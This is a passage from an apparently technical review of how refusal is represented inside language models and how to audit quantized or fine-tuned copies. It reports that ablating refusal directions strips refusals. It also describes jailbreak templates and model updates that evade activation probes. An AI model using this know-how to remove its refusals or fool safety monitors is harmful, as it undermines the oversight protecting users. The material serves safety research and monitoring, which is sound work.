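Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect. The test used 200 requests, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of the harmful and half of the harmless ones. Gemma refused at least 92 per cent of both kinds whichever direction was added. Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete questions had a weaker effect in Llama and practically none in Qwen. The directions differed mainly in the wording of the responses they produced. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human, and the one from incomplete questions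 produced short expressions of confusion. But any differences in how well the directions work are hard to see at strengths where a model refuses nearly everything.

Ablation gave a different picture. The table shows the percentage of previously refused requests, pooled across categories, that each model stopped refusing.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
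| General safety | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Hate speech | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
| Incomplete questions | 1.3 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| Wrongly refused harmless requests | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| Mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

Geometry can explain part of the difference between adding a direction and removing it. Suppose two categories have directions with a cosine of 0.5. Adding a vector along the first direction also moves the activation half as far along the second, and a researcher can compensate by doubling the strength. Ablation has no strength to adjust, and removing the first direction from an activation that lies along the second leaves 1 − 0.5² = 75 per cent of its projection onto the second.

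Even so, the low figures for the general safety direction are puzzling. Arditi and colleagues stopped nearly all refusals in the same Llama model by ablating a single vector, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also reports that refusals in the safety categories collapse when a safety direction is removed. The pooled test includes refusals for reasons other than safety, which may explain some of the gap. The single-category figures vary too much between models to show how many mechanisms there are. The mixed direction works more consistently, which indicates that the categories share a substantial component.

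The researchers looked for that common part with sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. For each category in Gemma and Llama, they picked out the features that were active more often on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. A small core of these features recurred across categories, but many others, such as those linked to legal disclaimers, appeared in only one or a few. The directions for different categories can therefore differ and still share the features that do most to cause a refusal.

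### How one direction can suffice when several take part

A small example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and later layers produce a refusal whenever the two numbers add up to more than 5.

| Request and intervention | Activation | Sum | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, unchanged | (4, 3) | 7 | Refuses |
| Harmful, first direction removed | (0, 3) | 3 | Answers |
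| Harmful, second direction removed | (4, 0) | 4 | Answers |
| Harmless, unchanged | (1, 1) | 2 | Answers |
| Harmless, 5 added along the first direction | (6, 1) | 7 | Refuses |
| Harmless, 5 added along the second direction | (1, 6) | 7 | Refuses |

Each direction passes both tests from the previous section: removing it stops refusal, and adding it causes refusal. Every combination of the two with non-negative weights also passes, so the two directions span a concept cone. A researcher who tested only the first direction would learn that it is enough to control refusal but miss that the second also contributes.

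Suppose that quantization sets the second number to zero, so that the harmful request produces (4, 0). The copy answers the request, but the projection onto the first direction is still 4, as in the original model. The difference in means, (3, 2), is a somewhat better measure, because the projection onto it falls from 5.0 to 3.3. But 3.3 is still more than twice the 1.4 of the harmless request in the original model, so a check with a lenient threshold would pass the copy.

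Projection onto (1, 1) would be a perfect measure here, because the later layers use that direction. The difference in means may point in a different direction, because it depends on which requests the researcher averaged. Real models are more complicated than a sum and a threshold, but the risk is the same. The more similar the training requests are, the more likely the extracted direction is to miss parts of the refusal signal that matter for other requests.

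In reasoning models, refusal also depends on the written reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that in models distilled from a larger one (trained on its outputs), small differences in the opening sentence of the reasoning could fully determine whether the model refused. The same patterns held across models distilled from the same larger model. A modified copy of such a model could match the original at the end of the template and still begin its reasoning with a different sentence.

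### Harmfulness and refusal as separate representations

Each direction described so far counts as a refusal direction because it can make a model refuse or stop refusing. It could do this by changing the model's representation of how harmful the request is, or by affecting refusal directly. Zhao and colleagues began to separate these two effects after noticing that models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the prompt omits the template tokens that normally follow the request. The request itself is unchanged, so the template tokens must contribute to the refusal.

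Their comparison of the two positions, described in the background section, suggests that activations group by harmfulness at the request's last token and by refusal at the template's last token. They point out that activations at the template's last token might also still reflect harmfulness, and that the model might have misjudged the harmfulness of the requests it handled wrongly.

Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction at the request's last token and a refusal direction at the template's last token. In Llama 2 the two had a cosine of only about 0.1. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so the usual test of sufficiency can't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues distinguished them with the test from the background section, asking the model whether a request could cause harm. They allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers and ran the test on both harmful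 and harmless requests.

| Request | Push | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | None | No |
| Make a cake | Towards harmfulness | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Towards refusal | No |
| Make a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | Away from harmfulness | No |
| Make a bomb | Towards refusal | No |

In the last row, the push towards refusal had no visible effect on the answer to the cake request, but it changed the answer to the bomb request to "No", which denies that making a bomb could cause harm. A vector that made requests seem more harmful would not do that. The push apparently makes words of refusal more likely whatever the question is.

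The clean pattern in the table depends partly on limiting the model to two answers. One of the researchers said that without this restriction, the output becomes mixed and the model sometimes declines to answer. This is still consistent with a direction that causes refusal.

The angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions also depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extracted both directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, their cosine similarity was highest around layer 12 and dropped in layers 20 to 28. The original procedure selected a refusal direction from layer 12 of the closely related Llama-3 8B. If the two models are alike in this respect, the standard refusal direction comes from roughly the depth where harmfulness and refusal are hardest to tell apart, and a projection onto it may measure a mixture of both.

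Other models differ. In Qwen2.5-7B the cosine stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network. But when Chua and colleagues compared five model families at one selected layer each, they counted Qwen and Mistral among those with the least separation on the prompt side. These findings are hard to reconcile, so anyone relying on the separation should measure it in the model they are using.

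The positions are not strictly divided either. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) took readings at the end of the template and found that a linear classifier could still easily detect harmfulness in languages such as Hindi and Turkish, even where the models often failed to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions may differ from one category of risk to another, while refusal directions are more alike. A harmfulness direction extracted from cybercrime requests, for example, may therefore be a poor measure of harmfulness in medical requests. The similarity among refusal directions is compatible with the 11 distinct directions described above, because several of those come from requests that models decline for reasons other than harm.

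Neither the refusal reading nor the harmfulness reading can safely replace the other, because either can be high when a model complies. Chua and colleagues found that successful prompts from one type of jailbreak, which rewords the request, activated Llama-3.1-8B's refusal direction at layer 27 while the harmfulness reading turned negative. The harmfulness reading can stay high with other jailbreaks and, according to Zhao and colleagues, after fine-tuning that trains a model to accept harmful requests. A check that measures only harmfulness, at the request's last token, could therefore give a normal result for a copy that no longer refuses anything.

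## Choosing what to measure: angle, projection or classifier

The usual measures of a copy's activations are the angle between the original refusal direction and a new one extracted from the copy, the average projection onto the original direction, and the performance of a probe, a simple classifier that labels each request from its activation. A copy can look intact on one measure and badly damaged on another.

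### One fall in score, three causes

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant. Projection onto the refusal direction is the same calculation with the unit vector's components as weights and no constant. Cao and colleagues instead used logistic regression to look for the weights that best separate harmful from harmless requests. Both methods flag a request if its score reaches a threshold.

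Suppose that harmful requests score 10 on average in the original model and harmless ones 0. Scores in each class follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 5. In three modified copies, the harmful mean has fallen to 4:

- In Copy A, the harmless mean is still 0, so the two classes have moved closer together.
- In Copy B, the harmless mean has also fallen by 6, so all scores have shifted by the same amount.
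- In Copy C, the classes are as far apart as before, but the difference between them has turned. Only 4 of its 10 units still lie along the original direction.

| Reading | Original | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful mean | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmless mean | 0 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Cosine with the original direction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Separation (d') | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Retention, frozen probe | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
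| Retention, refit probe | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| AUROC, frozen probe | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Harmful requests missed at threshold 5 | 0% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

In every copy, the mean for harmful requests is one standard deviation below the threshold, so the probe fails to flag 84 per cent of them. The copy may still refuse these requests.

### The angle between two directions

A researcher gets the cosine by repeating the difference-in-means extraction on the copy and comparing the result with the original direction. The cosine does not depend on length, so Copy A scores 1 although it has lost 60 per cent of its separation. Copy B also scores 1, because lowering both means equally does not change the difference between them. Only Copy C scores below 1, because its direction has turned.

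A cosine below 1 doesn't prove that anything has turned, however, because both directions are estimates from a limited number of requests. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, calculated how well two estimates from the same model should agree. Take *n* requests per class and split them into halves. Let δ be the true distance between the class means, σ the spread within a class in each dimension, and *d* the number of dimensions. The true difference contributes δ² both to the dot product of the two estimates and to their squared lengths. Noise adds 4dσ²/n to the squared lengths only, so the expected cosine is

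δ² / (δ² + 4dσ²/n) = 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d and ρ = δ/σ

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1,536 dimensions, Varshney measured a ρ of about 61 at layer 16. With 89 requests per class, κ is 218 and the expected cosine is 0.982.

Varshney then simulated quantized copies of this model. The 8-bit copy's refusal direction had a cosine of 0.9999 with the original, so there was no sign that it had turned. The 4-bit copy's direction had a cosine of 0.965 with the original. Within the 4-bit copy, directions estimated from random halves of the requests had a cosine of 0.980 with each other, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The cosine with the original was about three standard deviations lower, so the direction had probably turned. It matters that both halves came from the 4-bit copy, because quantization can also make the estimates noisier. The effect on refusal is unknown. Varshney withheld the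 refusal rates from a related experiment because nobody had checked its phrase-matching classifier against human judgment.

The same calculation makes some published figures hard to interpret. Chhabra and Khalili (2025) reported a cosine of 0.996 between the refusal directions of Llama-2-7B and a quantized copy, but not how many requests they used. By Varshney's estimate, directions estimated from two samples on the same unmodified model of that width would have a cosine between 0.958 and 0.998, depending on the number of requests and how well the model separates the classes. A cosine of 0.996 may therefore be weak evidence about whether quantization preserved the direction.

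### The average projection

Mean projection uses the original direction for every copy. For harmful requests, it falls by 6 in all three, which shows that each has changed but doesn't distinguish between them. Measuring harmless requests as well identifies Copy B, the only one where their mean projection has also changed.

The mean projection also hides differences between requests. Suppose the projections of 60 out of 100 harmful requests fall to around 0 and the other 40 stay at around 10. The mean is 4, as in Copy A, but most harmful requests now look harmless and the rest look the same as before. Separation would fall to 1.1 and AUROC to 0.7, both far below their values in Copy A. A report that gives the mean projection should therefore include the distribution too.

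The projection can also shift without a change in behaviour. Kaya compared projections prompt by prompt and found shifts along the refusal direction in some quantized copies whose compliance had not changed.

### Separation, ranking and errors

Separation is the distance between the class means divided by their pooled spread, and retention compares a copy's separation with the original's. Neither changes when both classes shift by the same amount, so Copy B has a retention of 1. Scale doesn't affect them either, so if a copy doubled every activation, its mean projection would double but its separation would stay the same. Low retention can mean that the means are closer together or that the scores are more scattered, and only the distance and the spread, reported separately, show which.

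How much a given retention matters depends on the starting separation. Copy A starts with a separation of 10, so 40 per cent of it is still enough to distinguish almost every pair of requests. With the same retention, a probe that starts at 3 would fall to 1.2, and its AUROC would drop from 0.98 to 0.80.

AUROC depends only on how the requests rank by score. It hardly changes when two widely separated classes move closer together, as in Copy A, and it doesn't change at all when every score shifts by the same amount. When Varshney simulated such a shift along the probe's direction, AUROC stayed at 0.8037 while accuracy at the old threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550, not far above guessing. Weakening the signal instead reduced AUROC by up to 0.13.

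In real models too, error rates can change much more than AUROC, which measures ranking. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that one backbone update raised a probe's false-alarm rate from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent but changed its AUROC by less than 0.006. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model, without a probe, on whether to approve commands. AWQ quantization lowered the AUROC of the model's danger ranking from 0.895 to 0.830, while its false approvals of dangerous commands rose from about 41 to 89 per cent.

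Counting the probe's errors at the original threshold reveals such failures directly. The count needs to include both missed harmful requests and false alarms, because if both means in Copy B had risen by 6 instead of falling, the probe would miss no harmful requests but flag 84 per cent of harmless ones.

Error rates don't explain the failure, though. Varshney suggests plotting each request's score in the copy against its score in the original and fitting a line. Copy B would give a slope of 1 and an intercept of −6, and Copy A would give a slope of about 0.4.

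### Keeping the probe or fitting a new one

A frozen probe tests whether the linear combination of activations that separated harmful from harmless prompts in the original model still separates them in the copy. A refit probe tests whether any linear combination does. The frozen probe gives identical results for Copies A and C, but refitting restores full separation in Copy C and recovers none of the lost separation in Copy A.

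In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for harmfulness and three other properties on two models and applied them unchanged to quantized and fine-tuned copies. AUROC barely changed under quantization but often dropped after fine-tuning. Probes refit on the fine-tuned copies recovered most of the loss, so a study that used only refit probes would have missed most of the change. Among Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned copies, those that refused less had a median retention at the template's last token of 0.38 with frozen probes and 0.67 with refit ones. Those copies therefore resemble a mixture of A and C.

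Freezing has to include any preparation of the data. Cao and colleagues standardise each activation before scoring it by subtracting an average and dividing by a measure of spread, and they keep the original model's values for both. Recomputing the average on Copy B would cancel its shift and hide the failure at the old threshold.

A successful refit probe is also weak evidence that refusal has survived. The copy's later layers may still respond to the original direction, and Copy C has only 40 per cent of its former signal along that direction. In that case, a researcher could recover the information with a new probe, but the part of the model that produces refusals could not use it.

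The readings therefore support different claims:

| Claim about a copy | Reading that can support it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Its refusal direction has turned | A cosine clearly below the agreement of repeated estimates within the copy | Whether the signal has also weakened |
| Its activations still distinguish harmful from harmless requests | Separation or AUROC of a refit probe on new requests | Whether the copy uses the distinction |
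| The original probe still separates the classes | Retention and AUROC of the frozen probe | Whether the old threshold still works |
| The original probe still works as set up | Both error rates at the old threshold | The cause of any failure |
| It refuses less | None of these; the copy has to answer harmful requests | Why it refuses less |

A probe's reading could replace a direct test of refusal only after someone had compared such readings with the answers of many copies. Probes can fail this comparison. Kadadekar tried four standard probes, and none identified the quantized copies that had become dangerous.

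### Information that the model does not use

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a probe can read information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this with a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B. They instructed the model to answer deceptively when labelling factual statements "True" or "False". They then ranked sparse autoencoder features by how closely each lined up with the probe's direction, and separately by how strongly the model's choice of answer responded to each feature. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists.

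They then removed groups of features from the activations. Removing features that were high on both lists changed 13 to 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equally large group that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. But removing the probe-only group changed the probe's score by 24 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the shared group. A modification that damaged probe-only features would therefore lower the probe's reading a lot but change behaviour little. The experiment concerns truth, so the proportions may differ for refusal.

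A position can also affect a model's answer even when a probe reads little from it, so a weak probe reading doesn't prove that the position is unimportant. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. It uses patching, which replaces part of one input's activations with those from another. In middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the tokens covering the objects, but patching those tokens changed the answer. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the same tokens, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

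To show that a copy's refusals still depend on the refusal direction, a researcher would have to repeat the ablation experiment on the copy.

### What else separates the two sets of requests

A probe may detect length, style or vocabulary instead of harm, because harmful and harmless requests usually come from different collections. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, using one harmful and one harmless collection at a time. Accuracy was above 98 per cent on new requests from the same collections, but often fell sharply on requests from others. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B, for example, recognised only 29 per cent of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 42 per cent of those in AdvBench.

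To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of requests with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Llama's probe correctly classified 21 per cent of the rewritten AdvBench requests as harmless. Paraphrasing the requests to remove the typical phrasing as well raised this to 96 per cent. Harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, produced false positives in 40 to 80 per cent of cases. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar datasets, usually with more than 95 per cent accuracy.

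When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were safe, the models classified at least 96 per cent of each collection correctly. The failure therefore lies in what the probes learned. Training on a single pair of collections makes such shortcuts especially easy to learn. Wang and colleagues also report accuracy at a fixed threshold, which can fall sharply when all the scores shift together, as in Copy B, even if their ranking is preserved.

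Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used more varied training data and measured ranking. The benchmark combined 18 collections of harmful requests, attacks and ordinary text. In Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 when training and test requests came from the same collections, and 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole collection at a time. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 points. A separate classifier could identify a request's collection from the model's activations with up to 96.6 per cent accuracy, so a probe could have used the collection as a shortcut. But 0.912 is still far better than guessing, which suggests that a probe trained on many sources learns something that transfers to new ones.

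The text after the request also affects the probe's score. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction to classify the input and applied the probe at the end of that instruction. This raised average AUROC on unseen collections by up to about four points. The probe ranked requests about as well when the instruction used the meaningless labels "A" and "B" as when it used "malicious" and "benign", and David and Fomin do not claim that their probe measures harmfulness itself. A comparison between an original model and its copy therefore needs identical text after the request, because a difference in wording alone could change the score.

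### Controls for a comparison between models

Using the same requests for both models doesn't remove these problems. A frozen probe that relies on sentence length will still separate harmful from harmless requests in any copy that represents sentence length, even if the copy's representation of harmfulness has changed.

Matching harmful requests with harmless ones reduces the most obvious differences between them. Cao and colleagues assembled 202 such pairs with identical word counts, and their probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in the original models. They also used XSTest, which pairs safe and unsafe requests with similar wording. Matching by topic alone is not enough, because the requests can still differ in length. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes. The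 harmful ones averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, so length alone distinguished the two sets with an AUROC of 0.654.

Comparing a probe with a classifier that uses only the words of the requests shows how much the activations add. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), the word-based classifier reached an AUROC of 0.813 and frozen probes on fine-tuned models reached 0.824 to 0.942, so at the lower end the activations added only 0.011.

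The probes of Cao and colleagues were less accurate at separating harmful from harmless requests when the requests came from new sources. Their AUROC was at least 0.998 on held-out requests from the original sources. On new sources, measured at the request's last token in the original models, the AUROC was 0.83 to 0.96 against ordinary harmless requests and 0.67 to 0.93 against harmless requests that looked harmful. Part of the near-perfect result therefore came from the choice of collections.

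The probe also needs to be evaluated on requests that weren't used to fit it, even though the model has changed. Zhang and colleagues had to withdraw a result because they hadn't done this. They had fitted a harm probe on plain requests and applied it to the same requests with some letters replaced by lookalikes from another alphabet, where it worked almost perfectly. With new requests, its AUROC was only 0.618 to 0.811, because it had partly been recognising individual requests. A quantized or fine-tuned copy creates the same risk, because its activation for a request usually resembles the original model's.

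A probe for an unrelated property shows whether a change is specific to harmfulness. Cao and colleagues trained one to detect whether a request was longer than the median for its class. In fine-tuned copies that still refused as before, this probe's median retention at the template's last token was 0.72. Some loss of separation at that position is therefore a general effect of fine-tuning, and only a larger loss suggests a change specific to harmfulness or refusal.

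### Harmful content before the last token

Even with all the controls above, a probe may miss harmful content because it reads only one token. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, trained probes on plain harmful and harmless requests and applied them at the final token of the prompt. The test used harmful requests from SorryBench, first in plain form and then inside jailbreak templates, which surround a request with role play or other misleading text. It also used harmless requests from XSTest that resemble harmful ones. The table gives the percentage of requests the probes flagged.

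| Requests | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain | 95.0 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Harmful, in jailbreak templates | 72.2 | 86.9 | 63.6 |
| Harmless, from XSTest | 23.0 | 32.5 | 36.0 |

A lower threshold would catch more jailbreaks but also flag more harmless requests. Giving the probe more capacity did not reliably help. Doda's probes first compress the activation to 64 numbers. Raising this to 1,024 improved jailbreak detection in Llama to 78.0 per cent but reduced it in OLMo3 to 55.7 per cent.

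Doda then applied the same probes to earlier tokens. Software could locate the original harmful request within the template in 279 of the missed jailbreaks, and the probe flagged the request in all 279. By itself this is weak evidence, because the probe also produced a high score somewhere in every harmless XSTest request. Flagging any prompt that contains a high-scoring token would catch every jailbreak but also reject all of those harmless requests.

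The sequence of activations was more informative. Doda compressed each token's activation to 64 dimensions and fitted two hidden Markov models, one to plain harmful requests and the other to plain harmless ones. These models describe how a sequence moves between a few unobserved states. A prompt counted as harmful if the first model fit its sequence sufficiently better than the second did. This method flagged 90 to 95 per cent of the jailbreaks that the final-token probes had missed, with a false-alarm rate of only 6 to 15 per cent on XSTest.

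A low score at the final token therefore does not show that a modified copy has stopped representing the harmful request. Doda's test sets contain no harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates, so the sequence method might be reacting to the unusual text around the request rather than to the request itself. Such text can have a large effect on its own. When Zhang and colleagues placed harmless, unaltered requests in a template that announced an encoded message, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals rose from 10 to 83 per cent.

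## Measuring whether a copy refuses less

To check a probe against a model's actual refusals, researchers usually measure harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. This figure depends on which requests they use, how the answers are sampled and who labels them. Any of these can change it by several percentage points, as much as many of the reported effects of quantization.

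### Choosing the requests

Many studies use direct requests from public collections. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, combined AdvBench and HarmBench and removed near-duplicates, which left 876 requests. The study's four models refused in 78.5 to 92.5 per cent of their responses. When models already refuse this often, such a set can reveal a large drop in refusals but only a small rise.

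The same modification can also look mild on one set of questions and severe on another. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) selected questions from an existing collection called XSafety. They had GPT-4o estimate ten times how likely a model was to refuse each question, dropped those that averaged below 50 per cent, and reviewed the rest by hand, which left 1,067. They then tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusal direction removed. On XSafety, 83.3 per cent of its answers were safe, compared with 93.8 per cent for the original model. On the selected questions, the figures were 63.3 and 93.1 per cent.

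Multiple-choice safety tests did not detect the change. On SafetyBench, which asks models to pick the safest or most ethical option, the original Llama and the version without its refusal direction both scored 73.9. The test measures what a model knows about safety, not whether it refuses. Several of the earlier audits that Kharinaev and colleagues review used only multiple-choice questions, so they provide little evidence about refusal.

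The test also needs harmless requests, because a copy that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful ones alone. Researchers use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. Kaya also used 210 harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. If a copy refuses more of both the harmful and the harmless requests, it has become more cautious in general, not better at recognising harm.

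### Labelling the answers

Matching phrases such as "I cannot" is a fast way to detect refusals, and it always gives the same reply the same label. It fails when a model declines in other words, or when it opens with a disclaimer and then complies. It also fails when researchers prefill the answer, writing its first few words themselves to see whether the model continues. As Kaya points out, the prefilled words then take up the part of the reply that the matcher checks.

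Most recent studies use a judge, a second language model that reads the request and the answer and assigns a label. Larsen had two judges label the same 35,005 answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the percentage of answers with each label.

| Label | Llama 3.1 70B as judge | Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 87.0 | 80.4 |
| Partly complies | 7.4 | 11.3 |
| Complies | 5.6 | 8.3 |

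The judges agreed on 89.1 per cent of answers, but they would have agreed on about 71 per cent by chance because both labelled most answers as refusals. Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, was (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) = 0.62. Changing the judge lowered the refusal rate by 6.6 points with no change to any model, so two audits that use different judges can report different refusal rates for the same copy.

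Some judges return a score instead of a label. The grader for StrongREJECT, a set of 313 forbidden requests, rates each answer from 0 to 1. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) counts answers that score 0.5 or higher as harmful. It warns that results depend on this threshold, the judge and the requests, which makes rates from different papers hard to compare.

Researchers usually check a judge against human labels, but people also disagree with one another. Kharinaev and colleagues had five linguists label answers from four versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The linguists' agreement was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The study's judge, Gemma 2 27B, matched the human labels in 92 per cent of cases.

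Kaya found lower agreement between a judge and human labels, 78 to 90 per cent depending on the model. In prefilled answers from Qwen2.5-3B, the judge marked 21.1 per cent as harmful and the human labeller marked 38.3 per cent. Much of the gap came from a limit of 128 tokens per answer. The judge usually marked an answer as harmful only if it contained the harmful content itself, whereas the labeller also included answers that had clearly begun to deliver it. The two disagreed on 27.9 per cent of answers that reached the limit and on 12.9 per cent of those that ended before it. One person did all the labelling, so these figures don't show how much a second person would have disagreed.

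Badly damaged copies are also hard to score because some of their answers are gibberish. For a 2-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B, the linguists rated 78.8 per cent of answers safe, 13.5 per cent unsafe and 6.3 per cent as errors, compared with 0.7 per cent errors for the original model. If a judge can choose only between safe and unsafe, and it labels gibberish safe, damage to the model can raise its safety score.

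### Answers that change without a change in the model

A model doesn't always give the same answer, even when the requests and the judge are fixed. Larsen ran each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, and 0 means greedy decoding. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of requests received more than one label. Some of these changes were only between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of requests with more than one label fell from 24.9 to 11.4 per cent.

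The table shows the percentage of requests whose label changed between seeds at a single temperature.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 17.2 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0 | 18.6 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.2 | 20.1 | 22.8 |

The changes at temperature 0 are surprising, since greedy decoding involves no random choice. Larsen attributes them partly to graphics processors, whose arithmetic can vary slightly between runs when they handle many requests together. Llama produced identical text in all five runs for 73.4 per cent of requests, but Qwen2.5 did so for only 17.6 per cent. The judge was also inconsistent, giving different labels to identical answers for nine of the 154 requests on which Qwen2.5's text never changed. However, when Kaya regenerated 100 replies from each of two unmodified models,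 every reply was identical to the first.

Requests are most often unstable when it is unclear whether the model should refuse them. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. By that measure, 89.3 per cent of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. A test set with many copyright requests will therefore show many changed answers even if the model stays the same.

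Compression changes individual answers in much the same way. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and Yi chat models with quantized copies on seven benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Up to 13.6 per cent of answers flipped between right and wrong, but accuracy changed by no more than 2 per cent because flips were about equally common in each direction.

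They explain this by the margin, the difference in probability between the model's first and second choices. When the margin is small, a slight disturbance can reverse the order. On MMLU, the average margin of Llama-2 70B was 0.758 for right answers and 0.434 for wrong ones. The 4-bit AWQ copy accordingly changed 3.8 per cent of the right answers and 9.5 per cent of the wrong ones. The wrong answers were fewer but changed more often, so gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

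Refusals can flip in the same way. Kaya made 8-bit copies of three small models and prefilled the first eight tokens of a compliant answer. The copies predicted text almost exactly as well as the originals. The judge's label changed for 9.6, 10.1 and 3.0 per cent of requests, but the harmful-compliance rates moved by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, all compatible with zero. An auditor who saw only the changed answers could have found dozens of requests that a copy had started to answer and missed a similar number that it had started to refuse.

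Dutta and colleagues found that copies with many flips wrote clearly worse answers in open-ended conversations, so flips do show that a copy differs from its original. They do not show whether the copy refuses more or less. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' token probabilities has the same limitation. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that this divergence tracks how much two models disagree but not in which direction.

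### Comparing the same requests under both models

A paired comparison measures whether the copy refuses less often than the original. The researcher gives both models the same harmful requests, with the same template and sampling settings, and counts the requests that only the copy answers and those that only the original answers. Subtracting the second count from the first and dividing by the total number of requests gives the change in harmful compliance. McNemar's test then gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each change were equally likely to go either way.

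An 8-bit copy can serve as a baseline for the 4-bit copy. If both show a similar net change in refusals, the 4-bit copy's change may have nothing to do with its lower precision.

Fine-tuned copies need a different control, because fine-tuning is expected to change a model's behavior. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated each fine-tuning run with five random seeds. It also fine-tuned models on answers they had generated themselves, which kept the training procedure the same without introducing new content. Safety fell much less than with new content, which suggests that the drop came mainly from the content of the training data rather than the procedure.

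At higher temperatures, one answer per request is often not enough. For Llama-3.1-8B, Larsen found that the label of a single answer matched the majority label of five answers in 98.7 per cent of cases at temperature 0, but only 90.3 per cent at temperature 1. With three answers, the match at temperature 1 rose to 94.8 per cent. Greedy decoding takes less compute and gives a more stable comparison, but it is a weaker guide to how a copy will behave when people run it at a higher temperature.

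A study's result also depends on how it combines repeated answers to the same request. In one of its tests, *Q-resafe* (2025) generates 49 responses to each request under different sampling settings. If each response had an independent 2 per cent chance of complying, the average compliance rate would be 2 per cent, but a persistent user who generated all 49 would have a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.98⁴⁹) of getting at least one harmful response.

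### What the audits found

Early results were mixed. Prosvirnin and colleagues summarise Hong and colleagues (2024) as showing that compression can weaken or strengthen a model's tendency to refuse, and that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or improves trustworthiness. According to Kharinaev and colleagues, Belkhiter and colleagues (2024) found that quantized copies resisted complex jailbreaks better than the original.

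Xu and colleagues (2024) tested 8-bit and 4-bit copies of Llama-2-7B and two Tülu 2 models on benchmarks of toxic language, social bias and truthfulness. According to Kharinaev and colleagues' summary, extreme quantization had unpredictable effects on how the models represented social groups, and the worst effects were on protected groups. This is a safety problem but not a change in refusal, so it neither supports nor contradicts audits that count refusals.

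Kharinaev and colleagues tested refusal more directly, using their 1,067 selected questions and four quantization methods. Besides AWQ, they used QUIK, which keeps the most important weights at higher precision, and two vector quantization methods, QUIP# and AQLM, which replace groups of weights with entries from a lookup table. The table below gives the percentage of answers the judge labelled safe.

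| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
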